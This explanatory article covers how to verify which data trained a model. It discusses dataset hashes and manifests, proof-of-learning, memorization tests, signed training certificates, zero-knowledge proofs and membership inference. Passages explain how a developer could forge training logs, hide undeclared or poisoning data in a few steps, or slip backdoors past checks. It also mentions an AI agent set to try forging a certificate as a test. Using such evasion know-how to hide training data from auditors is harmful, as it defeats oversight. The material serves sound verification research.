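LAION's upper bound of 2,236 links to abuse material covers only material that the partner organizations knew about by July 2024. Exact hashes also miss edited copies. About 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, possibly because websites had compressed or resized the images after LAION computed its hashes. Most of the images Thiel detected scored above 0.95, so the score thresholds probably removed some that the hashes missed.

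The stored hashes also protect people who download the images now, since their software can reject any that have changed. But if LAION downloaded the images again in 2023 to compute the hashes, an image that changed before then would have a hash for the new version and a safety score for the old one. LAION also uses MD5 for this check, an older hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 has no such known weakness.

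Researchers have since built on the cleaned list, for example in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Other datasets have had the same problem for longer. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. It had been available from one website since June 2019. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected showed abuse of minors, and it did not search for abuse images it had no previous record of.

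A hash match is also much less useful without a record of the file's source. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon used hash comparisons to find hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in its training data. Amazon removed the images before training and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which called the reports "inactionable" because Amazon could not say where the images came from. Amazon said its deliberately broad matching produced a high percentage of false positives, so the true number is uncertain. A manifest with a source address for each file would have given investigators a place to start looking.

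### Formats, signatures and official advice

Two widely known formats standardize such records. One is Croissant, which MLCommons, an AI industry and research consortium, released in 2024. A Croissant file describes a dataset, gives the location and hash of its files, and explains what each column means, so that different programs can load the data the same way. In 2025, the NeurIPS conference began to require Croissant files with new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track.

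SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing software components, added a dataset profile in version 3.0, also in 2024. The profile has fields for how the publisher collected and processed the data, its intended use, known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Croissant can describe a column of safety scores, but neither format defines what a score of 3 means, so scores from two datasets with valid files may not be comparable.

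A digital signature adds evidence of who published a manifest. The publisher uses a secret key to compute the signature from the manifest, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. One signature on a Merkle root covers every document in the tree. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that signs the hashes of a model's files. The same approach works for the shards of a dataset. The tool can record signatures in a public log through a service called Sigstore, similar to what Carlini and colleagues had recommended for datasets.

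In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published similar, voluntary guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to track where data comes from, verify it with hashes and sign trusted versions. For web pages that change after vetting, they advise publishers to attach hashes to the data they list and users to check those hashes at download.

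In 2026, some publishers still provide only one hash for a whole release, as the Metis-1.6 developers did. If a user's copy does not match, the user cannot tell which shard is wrong. With a separate hash for each shard, the user could identify the bad file and download only that one again.

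## How can a developer prove which data trained a model?

A developer can publish a Merkle root for its corpus and a hash of the model's weights, which lets outsiders check that neither the corpus nor the weights have changed. But the two hashes don't prove that the model was trained on that corpus. Both would still match if the developer had used a different corpus or added a private collection of forum posts.

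The most direct check is to train the model again on the stated data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that retrained every model would need as much compute as all AI developers combined. Rounding differences would also keep the new weights from matching the originals exactly.

A proof of training data is a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that stated data produced a given set of weights. It should almost always accept an honest developer's claim and almost always reject one that names the wrong dataset, using much less computation than repeating the training. A dishonest developer could try to cheat by inventing records of training that never took place, or by keeping the records of a real run and looking for a second, innocuous dataset that fits them.

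### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version of this idea in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted a way for model owners to prove that they had trained a stolen model, and for companies to check training that others had done for them. The developer keeps a log with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The log also records which documents were used in each training step, their hashes, and settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights.

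To check part of the log, the checker loads a checkpoint, gets the documents listed for the next *k* steps, confirms their hashes and repeats those steps. It then compares the resulting weights, *W*′, with the next checkpoint, *W*. To allow for rounding, the check passes if the distance between the two is within a tolerance δ:

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ δ

The checker also has to know which weights the training started from. A statistical test can show whether those weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own training log. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization that happened to perform well.

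Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues therefore repeat only the segments in which the weights changed most, because they expect faked logs to contain unusually large jumps. If one pass through the data takes 10,000 steps and the checker repeats five segments of 100 steps each, the checker needs only 5 percent of the documents. The developer can keep the rest private, provided it published their hashes beforehand.

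The log needs a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 14 terabytes. The developer can save fewer checkpoints, but rounding differences then build up over longer segments, so the checker has to allow a larger tolerance.

Faking a log can take less compute than honest training, contrary to what Jia and colleagues first argued. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the original researchers, produced false logs that passed the check with a fraction of the compute earlier attacks needed. The check allows for rounding differences, so a cheat can hide false steps within that tolerance. The checker also repeats only the segments with the largest changes, which lets the cheat influence which segments are repeated.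 Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training changes a network's weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists both robustness and use on very large models as unsolved.

Some of these problems can be fixed. A checker can pick segments at random, and the exactly reproducible training that Donaghy and colleagues developed would allow a tolerance of zero. But proof of learning has a more basic limitation for vetting data because its designers meant it to guard against thieves. A thief wants to avoid the expense of training, so a fake that costs as much as training is no use. A developer hiding part of its data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to conceal what it used.

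### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues start from a similar log but require the developer to commit to the data before training. The developer computes a seed, the number that controls all the random choices in the run, from the documents themselves:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents, and ∘ joins two strings. The developer chooses *r*, a short random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

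The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the documents, and which documents the developer holds out of training for comparison. If the developer later swapped the invented pool page for something else, the seed would change, nearly every document would move to a different position in the run, and the real checkpoints would not fit the new order. The developer could only find another dataset that fits by trial and error, which is infeasible with this many possible orders.

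This rule also blocks two tricks from the research on proof of learning: choosing starting weights that are already close to the final ones, and designing documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. But the developer must have the data, or at least a large batch of it, before training on it. The rule therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model learns from scores on its own output, which doesn't exist in advance. Many chat models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

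### A test based on brief overfitting

The seed does not show that the checkpoints came from real training. For that, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. They define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on document *d*)

where both losses come from the model with weights *W*. The table shows invented values for the pool page, which the model read between two checkpoints.

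| Checkpoint | Average held-out loss | Loss on the pool page | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.10 | 3.12 | −0.02 |
| After | 3.08 | 3.02 | 0.06 |

*M* rises by 0.08. The result for one document is weak evidence because losses vary for many reasons, but the average over a sample of documents is much more reliable.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-weight GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. On average, *M* was highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the documents, and then declined. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, whose developers had published the exact order of their training data. The pattern was clearer in the model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It was weaker near the end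 of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The test exposes several kinds of false records. In one experiment, the researchers switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint, as a developer might do to hide what happened in the second run. The weights jumped abruptly at the switch, and the model showed no sign of training on the documents from the earlier segments. When the researchers smoothed over such a jump by inventing checkpoints partway between two real ones, the invented checkpoints showed no sign of recently memorizing the documents they had supposedly just been trained on. A sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to reveal this.

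The same measurements can show whether a developer skipped documents it claims to have used. By definition, a tenth of the held-out documents fall in the bottom tenth for the rise in *M*. Far fewer of the documents the model trained on should fall there. If the developer skipped half of a segment, about a tenth of that half would fall there, which is 5 percent of the segment. So if only 3 percent of a segment's documents are in the bottom tenth, the developer skipped at most 30 percent of the segment. The checker can repeat any segment where this upper limit is suspiciously high.

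Undeclared documents are harder to detect because a checker can't measure the model's memory of text the checker doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single training segment, either 50 percent more web text or computer code equal to 5 percent of the segment (about 25 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the whole run). The memory test, using 1 percent of the declared data, showed nothing unusual in either case. But the extra training moved the weights further than in neighboring segments, and retraining the suspicious segment on the declared data confirmed that this data did not produce the saved checkpoint.

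A developer that adds less than this, in only a few segments, can escape detection. It could also skip as many documents as it adds, which would remove the telltale jump in the weights, though the test for skipped documents might then catch it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both may involve very little text. This is a serious gap because a few planted documents can affect even a large model.

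The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training, not counting any training segments the checker reruns. Choi and colleagues assume that the checker sees the data, weights and code and keeps them secret. They suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so that the checker receives only hashes outside those computers.

### How many steps to repeat

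Repeating some of the training at random catches a cheat with a probability that is easy to calculate. Suppose the checker repeats each step with probability *p*, and *k* of the steps are false. The chance of missing one false step is 1 − *p*, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

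| False steps | 0.1% of steps repeated | 1% repeated | 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a checker repeats 1 percent of the training steps, its chance of catching false ones does not depend on the length of the run. It is equally likely to catch 300 false steps in an 18,000-step run, where they are 1.7 percent of the steps, and in a million-step run, where they are 0.03 percent. But repeating 1 percent of the steps takes more compute in the longer run.

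A developer trying to hide undeclared text would therefore put it into as few training steps as possible. Each step of the GPT-2 run processed about 490,000 tokens, enough for nearly 500 web pages of a thousand tokens each. A checker who tested 1 percent of the steps would miss that step 99 times out of 100. Spot checks will usually find a large hidden dataset used throughout training, but they are likely to miss a few hundred pages placed in a single step.

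The formula depends on three conditions. The developer must commit to the result of each step before learning whether the checker will repeat it, or it could run only those steps honestly. Repeating a false step must always expose it, which may not happen if the rounding tolerance is large enough to hide the difference. The developer also must not get unlimited attempts. With 300 false steps and 1 percent of steps checked, about one run in 20 would pass, so a rich developer could keep training until one did.

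### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built their system, which they released as a preprint in September 2026, around these conditions. Their software records every training step instead of saving a full checkpoint every thousand steps. For each step, it

1. records short fingerprints of the weights, of the optimizer state (running totals that help set the size of each adjustment) and of the documents in the batch;
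2. runs the step and records new fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state;
3. computes a random number from those records and repeats the step if the number is below *p*, which is 1 percent in their tests;
4. signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous one.

Since the random number depends on the fingerprints from before and after the step, the developer has to commit to a result before finding out whether the software will check it. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record would invalidate the later ones. The software also signs each record with a new key and discards the old one. Every run must be registered before it starts, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so a developer can't quietly try again.

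Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint is a hash of a smaller projection, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a much narrower, fixed matrix. For example, suppose a row has three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the projection reduces them to the single number 0.6*a* + 0.64*b* + 0.48*c*. Changing any one weight changes this total, so a cheat who wants to preserve it has to change at least two, for instance by raising *a* by 0.8 and lowering *c* by 1. In general, if the projection reduces each row to *l* numbers, a cheat has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in a row to leave those numbers the same.

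On a model with 2.02 billion weights, running on two GPUs, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The checker can examine the finished certificate without a GPU. It reads the records in order, confirms the signatures and links, checks that the random choices followed the rules, and compares the released weights with the fingerprint. The memory needed does not grow with the length of the certificate.

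The certificate also lets people ask whether the model trained on a particular text. The software computes a rolling hash for every run of *L* consecutive tokens in a batch by treating the tokens as digits of a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. With three-token runs, base 10 and the prime 97, tokens 5, 2 and 7 give 527, which leaves a remainder of 42. If the next token is 4, the next run is 2, 7 and 4, which gives 274 and a remainder of 80. The real system uses a much larger prime, so different texts rarely have the same hash.

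Someone who wants to know if the pool page was in the training data can compute its hashes and look for them in the certificate. If all of them are there, the page was almost certainly in the data. If none is there, the recorded batches contain no stretch of *L* tokens from the page, though they could still contain a paraphrase, which would have different hashes. Liu and Sharma offer the check for presence even when the developer releases only the model's weights, but the check for absence only when it also releases its training data.

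Liu and Sharma describe the certificate as privacy-preserving, but the rolling hashes may reveal a lot about the training data. Neighboring runs share all but two of their tokens, so the relation between their hashes depends only on those two. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and anyone who knew the base and the prime could test them all by computer in a short time.

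In tests with a model of 100 million weights, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or substitute enough text to poison a model, even though it repeated only 1 percent of the training steps. Liu and Sharma also ran the memory test from Choi and colleagues, which could not reliably detect additions. But they spread the altered text evenly through training, which makes random checks more likely to find it. A developer that put the same text into one step would usually go undetected.

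The proven guarantee is also weaker than the spot-check formula. When the software repeats a step, it compares the projection, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. In the proof's worst case, a dishonest developer has found a change that affects neither the projection nor the optimizer state, so only that one weight can reveal it. If the change involves 22 weights out of 2 billion, the chance of detecting it is negligible. Ordinary training on undeclared text would probably alter the projection and the optimizer state too, so the spot-check formula is a better guide there. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a model's behavior without changing its projection, and found that any meaningful change was still detectable.

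Liu and Sharma's largest assumption is that the developer can't extract the signing keys from the recording software or change how it works. They hide the keys by deliberately obscuring the program, but it runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer controls everything else, including the training script and the storage. They had an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, try for eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed, but no professional has audited the software. A developer with a large security team and millions of dollars at stake would be a much harder test. Liu and Sharma also describe a stronger version that replaces the obscured program with cryptographic proofs, but they did not use it for these measurements.

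The certificate also depends on the weights the model had before the first record. Liu and Sharma assume that the checker has these starting weights and can see that they contain nothing undeclared. Computing them from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, would establish this for a model trained from scratch. The software also measures the size of the program that performs each step, because otherwise a developer could hide a dataset inside the program.

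### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as proving that a committed dataset produced a committed model while revealing nothing else about either. The checker doesn't need to see the data or rely on the developer's honesty.

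The developer first writes the training step as a long list of equations, then commits to all the numbers in them. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how a method called sumcheck handles the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Suppose the developer claims that about a billion terms (2³⁰) add up to a certain total. The checker can test this claim in 30 rounds without adding up the terms. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial and the checker replies with a random number, which determines what the developer must show next.

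If the total is false, the developer has to send a false polynomial in at least one round. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so comparing them at a point drawn at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities almost always exposes the difference. Over all 30 rounds, the chance that a false total passes is at most 60 in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 300 quadrillion.

A proof like this for every step, from known starting weights to the final ones, would rule out undeclared data. In principle, the developer could also prove that a stated classifier scores every committed document below 3, which would support a safety claim about data nobody else has seen. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training procedure, often a trade secret, is effectively part of the public proof.

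Proving a training step takes far more compute than running it. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that one GPU takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning, which doesn't train all the weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof is slow partly because it uses numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while GPUs are fast at multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. It also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software has to work on one layer at a time.

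If proving a whole training run also took a thousand times as long as the run, the proof for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models would occupy 10,000 GPUs for 65 days. Combining proofs with random checks would reduce the compute needed, but proving 1 percent of the steps would still take ten times as much compute as the training. The thousandfold figure comes from fine-tuning, so the multiple for pretraining could be higher or lower.

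The field is moving quickly, though. *zkDL* (2023), presented as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, took just under a second per step for a network of 10 million weights, according to Liu and Sharma. Three years later, researchers can prove steps for models over a thousand times larger, though only for LoRA fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step, with a proof that also ties the training data to a manifest of sources and licenses. That speed is hard to compare with zkDL's because, according to Xia and colleagues, the model's size was not reported. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs could work for the largest models, but Liu and Sharma describe the proposal as a formal sketch that relies on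 dedicated hardware.

Other researchers save compute by proving less. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Xia and colleagues prove that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs an auditor has chosen. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds and checking it takes under half a second, however long the training lasted. A model trained on undeclared data could achieve the same result, so the proof gives almost no evidence about what else was in the corpus. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) similarly replaces the record of every step with evidence that the final model is close to the best possible one for the data. This approach is harder to apply to large neural networks because their training can reach many different solutions.

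### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement of which program it ran. A training program running there could compute one hash of all the documents it reads and another of the final weights, then have the chip sign both together. An outsider could then compare the document hash with the published manifest without seeing the documents.

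Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, since the chip does the training itself and the only extra work is protecting and signing it. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Developers often have physical access to the machines they train on, so a dishonest one has many chances to look for flaws. A large run also uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the protection has to cover every chip and the connections between them.

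Akgül and colleagues warn that secure hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. A chip's signed statement might correctly show that it ran the standard training script, but the script would have trained on whatever files the developer gave it. The program also has to record the data, and someone has to check that the released weights are the ones that came out of the protected area, with no further training elsewhere.

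*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that tap the network between the chips and record the traffic, rather than relying on the main processors. People would have to trust only small, simple components. Checkers would later pick some of the records at random and repeat the computations on isolated machines. In the proposal, zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative to repeating the computations, if they become practical. The taps could detect data that a developer's own log leaves out, but only if they cover every connection through which training data can arrive.

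### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Whom or what the outsider must trust | What the developer reveals | Cost | Does it catch undeclared data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The checker, with secrets | Checkpoints and the data for repeated segments | Storage for checkpoints, plus repeated segments | Only in repeated segments, and known attacks defeat it |
| Seed and memory tests | The checker, with secrets | All data, weights and code | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments | Large additions, but not small ones in a few segments |
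| Training Witnesses | A hidden program on the developer's computers | Fingerprints of weights and text | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Usually, if it affects hundreds of steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The mathematics and the proof software | The training procedure | About 1,000 times the training step, for LoRA | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the result | The mathematics and the proof software | The claimed result | Under a minute for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | No |
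| Secure hardware | The chip manufacturer | Hashes of the program, data and weights | Low compared with proofs | Yes, if all the training took place inside it |

For a developer willing to show its data to an auditor, the least demanding reasonable option today is probably to compute the seed from the data, run the memorization tests, and rerun a random sample of training segments with reproducible software. These steps make it hard to hide a large second corpus. A developer that wants to keep its data secret has to ask outsiders to trust either a chip or a program running on the developer's own machines, because complete zero-knowledge proofs of pretraining are still far too slow.

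None of these methods would reveal which data trained an earlier model. Suppose a developer trains one model on the private forum posts, has it write a million articles, and trains a second model on those articles alone. The developer could prove that the second model trained only on the articles. Subliminal learning suggests that some of the first model's traits might pass to the second anyway. Jia and colleagues require a starting model to have its own log. To cover this case, that rule would have to extend to any model that wrote part of the data.

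A proof also applies to only one file of weights. People who download the file can hash it and compare, but customers of an online service never see it. Xia and colleagues note that a provider could advertise one model and run a smaller one. With the method they cite, proving that a 13-billion-weight model processed a single 2,048-token prompt takes close to 15 minutes, so for now most customers have to trust the provider about which model is answering.

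## What can outsiders find out without the developer's records?

Without the developer's help, an outsider has only the model and perhaps a document that the developer may have used. Membership inference is a statistical test, run on the model, of whether its training data included a given text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy risk in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where finding that someone's record was included would reveal that the person had been in hospital.

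The tests work because training on a text lowers the model's loss on it. Choi and colleagues' memory test relies on the same effect, but it needs the developer's checkpoints. An outsider usually has only the finished model, where most of the effect has faded.

### Why one score is weak evidence

The table shows invented losses per token for three texts. The reference model is a similar model that was not trained on any of the texts.

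| Text | In the training data? | Loss under the model | Loss under the reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning label | No | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Pool page | Yes | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.02 |
| New page about pool pumps | No | 2.47 | 2.50 | 0.03 |

The warning label looks most like training data when judged by loss alone, because its wording is so common that any model predicts it well. Subtracting the reference model's loss corrects for this, but the pump page then has the largest difference, perhaps because the model trained on more pages about pools than the reference model did. If the differences for unseen texts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, about one unseen text in six will have a difference at least as large as the pump page's.

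Some tests don't use a reference model. Min-K% Prob averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens, so stock phrases count for less. Another test divides the model's score by the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

### Tests that detected dates

Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a test gives a random training text (a member) a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

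Min-K% Prob looked promising at first, with an AUC close to 0.7. Its designers had used Wikipedia articles from before a cutoff date as members and newer articles as non-members. When Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, took both groups from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then compared the newer articles with older ones that the model's developers had held out of training. The AUC was 0.7, although the model had trained on neither group.

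A classifier can exploit such differences without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues built one that only counts words. It identified 94.7 percent of the members in the same Wikipedia benchmark while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members, far better than any test that examined the model.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using models whose shuffled training order is public. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and used the texts before it as members and the texts after it as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups differ only by chance, and word-counting classifiers could not tell them apart. Six published membership tests also failed to tell them apart on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly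 better than guessing.

### Stronger tests

These failures might have been due to weak tests. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of large text pools for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They could then compare the target model's loss on any text with the losses of reference models that had trained on it and others that had not.

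Even with 128 reference models, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model trained once on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the amount a common rule recommends. For the largest target, with about a billion weights, the AUC was only 0.553. It reached 0.753 for a smaller model that trained once on much less text than the rule recommends. Repeating the training data also raised the AUC, which went from 0.573 to 0.797 for one model over ten passes. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be in another model's training data, 287 were not in it. The test's verdict on a single text could also change when the researchers changed the random order of training.

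Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single document more directly. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one to insert. As the reference, they used the institute's own model, which had the same training apart from the inserted documents.

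When researchers inserted a new document into the training data once, its loss fell by 0.022, raising the probability of its tokens by about 2 percent on average. Loss fell by 0.042 on scientific papers they never inserted, because training on some papers makes a model better at predicting others. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. A fall in loss alone therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on a particular paper, which is the same problem as with the invented pump page.

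With this nearly ideal reference model, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, the main test caught 3.8 percent of members. If one in 100 suspected documents were in the training data, only about 4 percent of flagged documents would be members. Better calibration raised the share of members caught to 31.4 percent. Papers inserted several times were easier to detect, and the test caught most of them once they had appeared between four and eight times. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

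### The missing false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to using any such test as proof against a commercial developer. To persuade a judge, an author needs to know how often the test would flag the text if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring that rate requires retraining the model many times without the text. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computation.

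Authors can try to estimate the rate from other texts, but newer articles differ in date and topic. Articles published just before and just after the model's cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have last copied the website a year earlier, in which case none of these articles are in the training data.

Comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts, which the developer could not have collected, can still wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could as easily have published a book about "Leo Osborne". If a developer excluded her books but kept Wikipedia, its model would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter", because publication spread that name across the rest of the web.

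This argument seems right for ordinary texts and closed models. It leaves room for evidence in which the author controls the randomness.

### Random markers and held-back twins

An author can draw a meaningless marker at random, such as a nine-digit number, and hide it in the web page before publishing. Later, the author ranks the published marker by the model's loss against others that were equally likely to be drawn. If there are *N* possible markers and the model's training did not depend on which one the author drew, then

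chance that the published marker ranks among the best *k* ≤ *k* / *N*

With 1,000 possible markers, the author's marker would rank first by chance at most one time in 1,000. The author doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else was in the corpus. The marker must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it or writes about it, which avoids the Harry Potter problem.

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports placing marker text in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) spreads a random marker across a whole collection of documents. Such markers become harder to detect as the training data grows, but remain detectable if the model grows too. The paper confirms that the method is feasible on a model with 176 billion weights.

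But ordinary corpus cleaning may remove the markers. Extraction programs can drop hidden text, and the filters for Dolma 3 delete pages with too many symbols and remove long passages that recur across documents. So an author who finds no trace of a marker learns little about whether the developer used the page.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes how authors can use ordinary-looking text to test whether a model trained on their documents. A language model rewrites each document several times, and a different random key slightly changes its choice of words each time. The author publishes one version and keeps the others private. If the model being tested consistently predicts the published versions better than the private ones, it probably trained on them.

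The method was tested on a Pythia model trained on 6.7 billion tokens that included rewritten questions from four benchmarks, each making up less than 0.001 percent of the text. For each benchmark, the chance of seeing so large a difference if the model had not trained on the questions (the p-value) was below one in 1,000. The method did not flag any of the models that had not trained on the questions. Its drawback is that authors must publish a machine-reworded version of their text before the developer collects it.

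For text already online, Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence a short prompt that makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage. If each of 50 tokens had two equally likely options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible passages. An author who tried 1,000 prompts would then have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the exact passage by luck. The model could still have learned the passage from another site that quoted it.

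Failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 training texts among their 1,000 top-ranked texts. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper or novelist usually has many texts, and weak evidence from each can add up. In the invented example, the differences for single unseen texts had a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard deviation for the average of 25 independent unseen texts would be 0.004, so an average difference of 0.02 would be hard to explain by chance.

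Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when they used a reference model retrained from the public recipe in a different order, and 87 when they used the public checkpoint from before the final stage. These numbers apply if the tester has a similar unseen document to pair with each suspected one.

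The "dataset inference" method from Maini and colleagues needs no close reference model, but it needs more text. It combines many membership tests because no single test worked on every kind of text. The tester uses half of the suspected texts and half of the texts known to be unseen to learn which tests are informative, then compares the remaining halves. About 1,000 texts were enough to distinguish training data from held-out data in every part of the Pile, the public corpus behind Pythia, with p-values below 0.1. That cutoff allows a false alarm in one case out of ten, which would be lenient in court. The method gave no false alarms when both groups were unseen.

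Averaging also makes any systematic difference between the groups easier to detect. If the unseen texts are drafts or come from a later year, a large sample therefore makes a false accusation more likely. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that suitable unseen texts are rarely available and proposes generating them with a language model. But synthetic text can differ systematically from the author's writing, so the tester has to correct for that difference.

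A collection test can also miss real effects. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) works through a privacy test that flags one of 1,000 non-members. The result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the test also flags at least seven of 1,000 members. With eight records flagged in total, the chance that seven or more would be members by luck is 9/256, or 3.5 percent. If the test flagged only six members and one non-member, the corresponding chance would be 6.3 percent. Over repeated experiments, the test reliably detects leaks only if they affect at least 1.2 percent of members. Trying several tests and reporting the best one raises the false alarm rate above the stated 5 percent.

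### Tests based on training order

Developers usually shuffle their data before training, and this random order can serve the same purpose as a random marker. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model derives from another. The test relies on models retaining later training examples better than earlier ones, much as a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written over, keeps only traces of its older text.

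Suppose a company releases a chatbot that may be a modified copy of an open model. An outsider can test this by taking examples from the open model's training data, measuring the probability that the chatbot assigns to each, and computing the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. If the chatbot is independent of that training run, any correlation is due to chance, whatever the data contains.

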